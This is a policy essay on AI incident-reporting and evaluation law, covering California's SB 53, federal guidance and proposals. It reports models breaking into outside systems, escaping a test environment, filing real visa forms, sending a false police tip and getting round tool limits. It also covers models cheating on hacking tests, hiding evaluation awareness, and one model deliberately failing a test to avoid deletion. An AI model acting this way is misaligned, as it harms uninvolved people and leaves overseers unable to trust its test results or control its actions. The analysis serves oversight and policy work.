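The emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a poor reason to exclude an attack that OpenAI's own models carried out, though it makes sense for an ordinary hack, such as a thief breaking into OpenAI's payroll system.

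If OpenAI had been required to report, it would have had to provide little more than the date and a short summary. The state would have kept the report confidential, so the public would probably have learned less from it than from OpenAI's own announcement. The laws in New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents the same way, so a similar breach in 2027 might not be reportable there either, unless New York's regulator uses its power to add requirements.

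OpenAI did notify the European authorities, according to GovAI, but notices there also go to officials rather than the public.

### How the public learned of each incident

Several more incidents became public over the next three months.

| Developer | What happened | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents hijacked a German website in May | Journalists at Reuters, months later |
| OpenAI | An unreleased model escaped a test environment and posted on the software site GitHub | OpenAI, 20 July |
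| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | The victim, 16 July; OpenAI identified its models on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Models gained access to outside systems in four incidents during hacking tests | Anthropic, 30 July and 9 September |
| Anthropic | A model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations during a British government test | The government tester, 4 August |
| Meta | Agents gained access to outside systems | Meta, soon after OpenAI |
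| Anthropic | Models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them government sites | Anthropic, 9 October |

None of these disclosures came from a legal duty. Most were voluntary, and some were detailed and embarrassing, so the developers deserve some credit. But voluntary disclosure missed the German incident, and KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence did not mean they had had no incidents. California already requires companies to disclose when hackers breach their data, so a hacked company may have to disclose an attack that the attacking model's developer can keep secret.

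The table also cannot show whether developers have sent confidential reports about other incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

Anthropic found several of its incidents only by searching old records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases. The search missed a fourth, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. In all four, Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

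SB 53's 15-day limit runs from discovery, so a developer that never searches its records never faces a deadline.

The British case shows the value of an outside tester. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its normal practice at the time. The institute published the findings itself, so the public did not have to rely on Anthropic to disclose them.

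### Visa forms and a false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for reading web pages. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the agencies publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

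One of them was the State Department. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

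In July another model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a killing. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, but most of it passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. Better monitoring would therefore have helped more than a 72-hour deadline running from discovery, which would have saved only a few days.

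Neither episode seems to meet any of California's four definitions. Nobody was hurt, and Anthropic did not say the models had deceived it. Anthropic called the real-world impact of the cases minimal, which seems fair. Still, the mistake that produced 20 unwanted applications to a government department could do more harm on a website that processes payments.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of such attacks. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had supported only after Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

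OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents and improve security throughout development. But OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach, but probably not the visa applications or the false police tip, which used forms open to anyone, or agents that attacked only their developer's own systems.

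Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company specialising in AI control systems, thought the extra costs could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A year earlier, OpenAI had itself warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

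On the more favourable reading, OpenAI learned something from the breach. Calvin had followed its earlier dealings over SB 53 and found its claim of support "a little funny", but he welcomed the request. He said it helped to hear from OpenAI that a model could be dangerous before release, because many policymakers still found this surprising. Kimura also accepted that the rules might be both necessary and good for OpenAI's business.

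The burden of its own precautions probably explains much of OpenAI's position. It had paused some training, and it said that making its testing secure had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI loses ground to rivals that don't have to take the same precautions, so it has a reason to want a rule that binds everyone. The argument that OpenAI wants regulation to keep out smaller competitors is weaker than it sounds, because most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. That argument would become stronger if legislators applied the new monitoring duty to smaller companies too.

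### California's response

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, too late for an easy amendment. But on 9 September Newsom signed two laws on outside assessors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organisations, which assess AI systems for safety. AB 1405 requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law.

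Both laws are binding, but neither makes a developer hire an assessor. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing. This is a fair concern, since Illinois will require audits from 2028 and auditors might have to satisfy two sets of rules. But without rules on independence, a developer could choose an auditor that gets most of its income from that developer.

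Newsom then turned to the reporting threshold. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, told state agencies to publish application rules for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and brought forward work on the auditor register. It also asked for recommendations on four possible changes:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' offices;
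- having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control, including the incidents developers had recently disclosed.

Newsom's order binds state agencies, not developers. Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that it revived parts of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote that bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

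The recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and release, and report a wider range of incidents. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

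If legislators adopted the testing proposal, California law would require testing for the first time, instead of relying on whatever a developer's framework promises. Until then, the recommendations have no legal force. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, urged Newsom to call a special session rather than wait. Both statements come from the governor's own collection of praise, so they are a poor guide to how much opposition a bill would face.

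California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, after Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced an investigation of the breach. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack depends partly on what it knew in May, which METR and Redwood Research had agreed not to examine. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records with little success, but a court can order the company to produce them.

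### Federal statements and voluntary guidance

The federal response became more forceful after Anthropic's October disclosure. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a task force the White House had recently set up, told the news site Axios that developers must disclose incidents and remedy them, and that this was a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

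The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a system for reporting breaches and other incidents. It had already called reporting mandatory without settling how companies should do it. The meeting also began a 120-day period, ending in February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

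Companies may comply anyway, because they want federal contracts or fear stricter treatment. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They are also overseeing an accord that AI chief executives signed with President Trump in September. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A company that broke it might suffer politically, but a court could not enforce a moral obligation.

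The day after the task force met, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents. The practices include keeping evidence, being able to stop agents quickly, telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information with the public.

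The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. The event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. If an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, the event is not mainly a control incident, because somebody instructed the agent. The guidance also covers near misses if the risk of a control incident was foreseeable or imminent.

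Under the federal definition, the Hugging Face breach was plainly an incident, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications look like one too. A developer would not have to decide whether its model had been deceptive, or wait for someone to get hurt, before reporting. This makes the definition a much better trigger for early reports than California's, but so far it is only advice.

It could also be too broad. It covers breaches of implicit as well as explicit limits, and it is unclear whether using a link-shortening service to get around a tool's restrictions counts as "significant". The agencies left a severity scoring system to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, still listed sharing incident information as future work.

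### Seven proposals and the objections to them

On 18 September GovAI, a think tank that studies AI governance, proposed seven changes to reporting rules in the United States and the EU:

- Require developers to report near misses.
- Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, where the Hugging Face breach began.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
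- Make it easier to tell who is responsible for an agent. Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it days before OpenAI made the connection.
- Specify which data developers must keep. Anthropic could find its January incident in August only because it still had the transcripts.
- Test a safe harbour to encourage early and candid reports.
- Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

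The first two would probably have made the Hugging Face breach reportable in California. But the public could have learned more from an independent investigation, because OpenAI disclosed the breach anyway and then limited what outsiders could examine.

The most practical objection to wider reporting is that officials could receive far more reports than they can read. Anthropic had to review 9.2 million transcripts to confirm four serious incidents, and a badly written rule could send thousands of trivial cases to an office with few AI specialists. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists how to triage incident information among the choices California must make early in implementing SB 53. A severity score would help, as would letting developers group minor cases into a regular summary.

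Short reporting deadlines can also cause problems if engineers have to spend the first day of an attack writing a long report instead of trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with the response, the law could require only a simple notice at first, with details later.

Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it may skip the assessments or make them less rigorous. Polinsky and Shavell identified the same weakness in laws that require disclosure without testing. Arnold and Llerena propose the same kind of remedy, a minimum standard for the assessments.

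Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. A full account of how an agent got into a system could help someone repeat the attack, and could reveal how a company trains its models. These reasons justify restricting access to parts of a report, but they don't excuse the company from making one. Too much secrecy can also defeat the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict sharing of developers' assessments of internal use, because the federal agencies best able to act on those assessments may never see them.

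Some opponents of state rules, including Representative Ro Khanna of California, think the federal government should regulate AI instead. It has more expertise than the states on cyberattacks and national security, but Congress has not passed such a law. A report written for a state could also later go to a federal agency with little extra work.

Liability may be the hardest problem. Hoefer explains that a useful report describes what failed, which safeguards fell short, and when engineers knew. Plaintiffs and prosecutors want the same information. After California's lawsuit, any developer's lawyer would have reason to advise writing as little as possible.

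A safe harbour could reduce that fear, as it does for pilots who report their own mistakes. But a developer might use it to escape responsibility for a breach it could easily have prevented. Legislators could protect only the report, so that plaintiffs could not use it in court but could still demand the developer's emails, logs and test results.

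## What the older cases predict for AI evaluation reporting

A safe harbour might encourage developers to report incidents, but an incident report reveals a danger only after something has gone wrong. Suppose a new model could shut down a hospital's computer network. Nobody has anything to report until someone uses it that way, so only an evaluation could reveal the danger in advance. But an evaluation can miss a danger it wasn't designed to find, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

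Developers will probably resist a duty to run evaluations more than a duty to report incidents. An incident report costs little and describes something that has already happened. Evaluations cost more, can delay a product and may give a regulator grounds to block it. Someone also has to decide which tests count. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all have laws on incident reporting, but only the EU directly requires developers to run evaluations.

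### AI and the six conditions

Congress already has a detailed bill to work from. Two Republican congressmen introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that depend on a developer's size. The bill draws on the larger Great American AI Act, whose draft appeared before the Hugging Face breach (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

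The table applies the six conditions from the older industries to AI as of December 2026.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster with identifiable victims | Absent | AI has caused no mass-casualty event, and the Hugging Face breach injured nobody. |
| Draft | Met | The FRONTIER Act and California's November recommendations both cover incidents and evaluations. |
| Measurement by outsiders | Partly met | Government and independent testers examine leading models, but often need the developer's permission. |
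| Forced documents | Absent | California's lawsuit could make OpenAI release internal records, but it began only in November. |
| Rules elsewhere | Met | Developers face separate laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. |
| Gatekeeper or split | Partly met | OpenAI and Anthropic have supported binding rules that other technology companies oppose, but AI has no gatekeeper as powerful as the medical journals. |

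Outside measurement is the hardest of these to score. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading systems before and after release and works with developers to improve their safeguards. In July 2026 AISI checked five leading models for cheating on hacking tests, and all five cheated, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). The engineers who caught Volkswagen only needed to get hold of a car, but an outsider cannot test an unreleased model or read a developer's logs unless the developer agrees.

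AI's position most resembles that of chemicals before the 2016 reform. Reformers then had draft bills, outsiders' counts of untested chemicals and a growing number of state laws, but no single disaster to point to. Congress passed the reform 32 years after the first warning, but only eight years after California, Maine and Washington passed their chemical laws in 2008. It passed the federal law on drug trials two years after Maine passed its own. If Congress took two to eight years to follow California's AI law of September 2025, it would act between 2027 and 2033. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two cases, and a disaster could shorten the wait considerably.

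Conditions are less favourable for a duty to run evaluations. American states do not yet require particular tests, so a national testing rule would not spare developers from conflicting state rules. California could change this in 2027 if legislators adopt the governor's proposal for independent testing.

### Five predictions

The older cases support five predictions about American law.

| Prediction | What would prove it wrong |
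|---|---|
| The federal government will make developers report incidents before it makes them run evaluations. | A federal duty to evaluate takes effect first, or at the same time. |
| Any federal law that makes developers report will override state laws on the same matter. | Congress passes such a law and leaves the state laws in force. |
| California will lower its reporting threshold by the end of 2027. | On 1 January 2028 developers still have to report only the four kinds of incident in the 2025 law. |
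| Developers that must publish evaluations but need not run them will test less. | Large developers' reports cover as many dangers, as thoroughly, in 2029 as in 2026. |
| No state will fine a developer for a late or missing incident report before 2029. | A state does so. |

Reporting came before testing in several of the older cases. In Europe, the duty to report sick cattle preceded routine testing for mad cow disease by about a decade. For American chemicals, the duty to report substantial risks came forty years before a practical power to order tests. For medicines, testing came first, because Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people whom a simple animal test would have saved. If an AI disaster exposed an equally obvious missing test, Congress might require evaluations first. The prediction that incident reporting will come first would also be wrong if the FRONTIER Act passed with its risk assessments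 intact and they took effect at the same time as incident reporting.

The prediction about preemption rests on the laws of 2007 and 2016, both of which gave industry relief from state rules. The draft Great American AI Act would block state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but only for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that no existing preemption law uses that phrase, so it is unclear how many state laws the courts would strike down. Preemption has opponents in both parties. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). This opposition seems more likely to stop a federal law than to produce one without preemption.

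California's threshold should fall for the same reason the threshold for cars did after the Firestone crashes. The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in the rules, and both the governor and OpenAI now want to close it. The breach has influenced Congress too. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add provisions on containing AI systems. A lower threshold may not last, though. The car safety regulator stopped collecting reports of many minor crashes in 2025, four years after it began requiring them.

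The prediction about reduced testing is the least certain. It follows from Matthews and Postlewaite's result that a duty to disclose can remove the incentive to test, and the shortage of safety data on new chemicals in the 1980s fits it. There is a hint of the same problem in AI, where Bullock says xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. But AI developers have reasons to test that the company in the solvent example lacked. They can fix many of the faults they find and advertise some abilities, such as skill at hacking. The EU also requires evaluations of the most capable models sold there. If a law that required only publication did reduce testing, it would therefore do so mostly for models that a developer used internally or did not offer in Europe.

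It would also be hard to tell whether such a law had caused any decline. Developers might drop tests every model now passes, or combine several narrow tests into one realistic one. The number of pages or tests would then fall even though the evaluation programme had improved.

The prediction about fines assumes that states will act as slowly as the FDA did on missing trial results and the car safety regulator did on Honda's missing claims. States might move faster, because they have only a few large AI developers to watch and California has already sued one of them.

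### Differences from the older industries

Leading AI developers already test their products and publish unfavourable results. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic changed its published estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". A company that tests and publishes voluntarily has little to lose from a law that requires it to, so developers may resist much less than chemical companies did.

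Developers can still choose which evaluations to publish, so AI has more in common with medicines than with chemicals, and a register like the one for drug trials might do more good than a general duty to publish. Registering evaluations would be harder than registering trials, because engineers run many small tests while building a model. A register would have to be limited to the evaluations that a developer used to decide whether a model was safe to release.

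Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so they can easily organise against a rule they dislike. They are also easy to supervise, because a small office could read everything they sent, whereas EPA started with 62,000 chemicals. Having so few companies also makes anonymity difficult. California's yearly summary of incidents must leave out names, but readers may be able to guess which of five or six companies was involved.

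AI products also change much faster than chemicals. EPA could spend years on a single chemical without the product changing. Anthropic's Fable 5 was publicly available by June 2026. Fable 5.1 followed, and by 10 November Pogorelec (2026) had reported on Fable 5.2 in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If a law named specific AI tests, they could be obsolete before the first deadline. Legislators could let an agency choose and update the tests, but agencies often write rules late.

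#### Secrecy and foreign rivals

Some evaluation results are too dangerous to publish in full, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared with redactions. Redaction is easier to accept if a competent, independent official has read the full text, but officials may not be independent. In November the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been answering informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). If officials see results that the public cannot, political pressure on those officials is harder to detect.

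The government also has national security powers that it seldom used against carmakers or drug companies. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock argues that the government had to improvise with laws written for other purposes, and that the company had no chance to contest the decision beforehand. Developers who fear another sudden ban may prefer a predictable requirement to evaluate their models. They may also become more reluctant to publish results that could trigger a ban.

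Foreign rivals could escape American rules, although this has not always been a problem in other industries. REACH covers chemicals that American companies sell in Europe, and the medical journals' rule applied to trials in Poland and India. A country can likewise require foreign AI developers to report if they want to sell there. But a developer that gives away its model weights may not need access to that market, and people can keep using the copies they have downloaded. Foreign competition is therefore a fairly strong argument against rules that would delay a release for months, but a weak one against requiring incident reports, which take little time to write.

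### When a model suspects a test

A mandatory evaluation is most useful if the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

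A score is much harder to interpret when the model considered that it might be in a test, even though this doesn't mean the model believed it was or acted differently as a result. Suppose the law requires a developer to report how often its model breaks a safety rule, and the model does so in 4 of 1,000 test runs. The official score is 0.4%. Now suppose that in 960 of those runs the model considered that it might be in a test, and that all four violations happened in the other 40. The violation rate in those 40 runs was 10%. That rate might be a better guide to how the model will behave in use, but 40 runs are too few for a reliable estimate, and their tasks may have been unusual in other ways.

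The error can also go in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse in a test than it would elsewhere. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a model that had tried to attack real people during one of AISI's hacking tests. It often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to think the situation is simulated.

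Evaluators disagree on how to measure awareness of testing. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 counted only cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, a stricter definition than the one behind AISI's figure. The audit found such cases in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models, as cheema noted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Cheema also criticised Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

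Reading a model's output may not reveal whether it has detected a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time but mentioned it in 11% of interactions. IAPS also describes a model that worked out the right answers to a test and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort measurements of what a model can do as well as how it tends to behave.

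The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that evaluation results alone are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume. This is a good reason not to set a legal pass mark yet, but a weaker reason to abandon mandatory evaluation, because regulators could also require developers to report how often the model identified a situation as a possible test, how they checked for this, and how much its behaviour changed when it did. Monitoring models in real use is the closest equivalent to Europe's on-road emissions tests, so incident reports are more valuable when evaluations are unreliable.

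AI evaluations can also be dangerous themselves. Unlike a crash test, which destroys one car on private land, AISI's hacking test led agents to act against people who had nothing to do with it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluations. A law requiring more companies to run such tests would also need to set security standards for them.

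### Positions on mandatory reporting

In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and others favour an approach they call "trust but verify", in which developers design their own safety practices but must disclose the evidence, and public bodies have ways to check it. Officials can then use what they learn to guide stricter laws. Ziosi and others want to avoid the risk of locking in bad rules by regulating AI too early, but also the risk of leaving people exposed to serious harm by waiting. Some contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.

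This approach suits a field in which nobody yet knows the best tests. But it could fail as American chemical regulation did before 2016, when the EPA struggled to order tests. "Trust but verify" would avoid that problem only if the government could demand new evidence as well as check what developers chose to provide. The Carnegie report says that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

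Supporters of licensed outside verifiers want someone other than the developer to judge whether its precautions are adequate. Bullock's main argument is that auditors may compete to cause the least trouble under the Illinois law, because developers choose and pay them. The draft Great American AI Act would let a federal agency license auditors, set minimum standards, write conflict-of-interest rules and revoke licences. Bullock also thinks the government should start building this expertise now, because it could not build it within a few months of an emergency.

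NetChoice, a technology trade group, objects that the audits could expose trade secrets. Confidentiality rules could reduce that risk, as they do for other inspectors. A more serious weakness, which Bullock acknowledges, is that the draft does not clearly specify what happens if an auditor finds a developer's precautions inadequate. American meat inspectors have had a similar problem with *Salmonella* tests since the Supreme Beef ruling. Public Citizen, a consumer group, adds that the rules will achieve little without federal staff to enforce them.

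Others think the current laws cover too few systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of the risk from an agent built with it. They would consider how independently the agent acts, what tools it can use and where people deploy it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The developer of such a model may never learn of an incident, because other people run the copies. Matias and Zhang therefore want reports from companies throughout the supply chain, including those that build and use agents.

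A rule limited to frontier developers will miss many incidents. But requiring thousands of smaller companies to report would probably produce uneven reports, as happens when regulators rely on individual doctors to report side effects. Matias and Zhang propose common standards and an easy way to report, and both would help. For small users of AI, a voluntary system like NASA's might work better than a threat of fines, while the largest developers remained under a binding duty to report.

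Americans for Responsible Innovation instead wants to require developers themselves to disclose how they use AI to create new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). These disclosures could reveal risks that arise before a product exists, which customers' incident reports cannot capture.

Critics of mandatory evaluation fear that it will protect the largest companies from competition. Early drug regulation drove out small producers, which gives this fear some support. An evaluation can cost a small developer about as much as it costs a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small developer's budget. The draft Great American AI Act limits this problem by applying its main duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

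Current evidence gives more support to their objection to premature standards. If the law rewarded a good score on a fixed test, developers would have a reason to train models to pass that test, and models that recognise it could make the result meaningless. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to evaluate particular dangers and publish their methods, while letting the choice of test change. Developers would then have some freedom to choose weak tests, so someone independent would still need the power to reject them.
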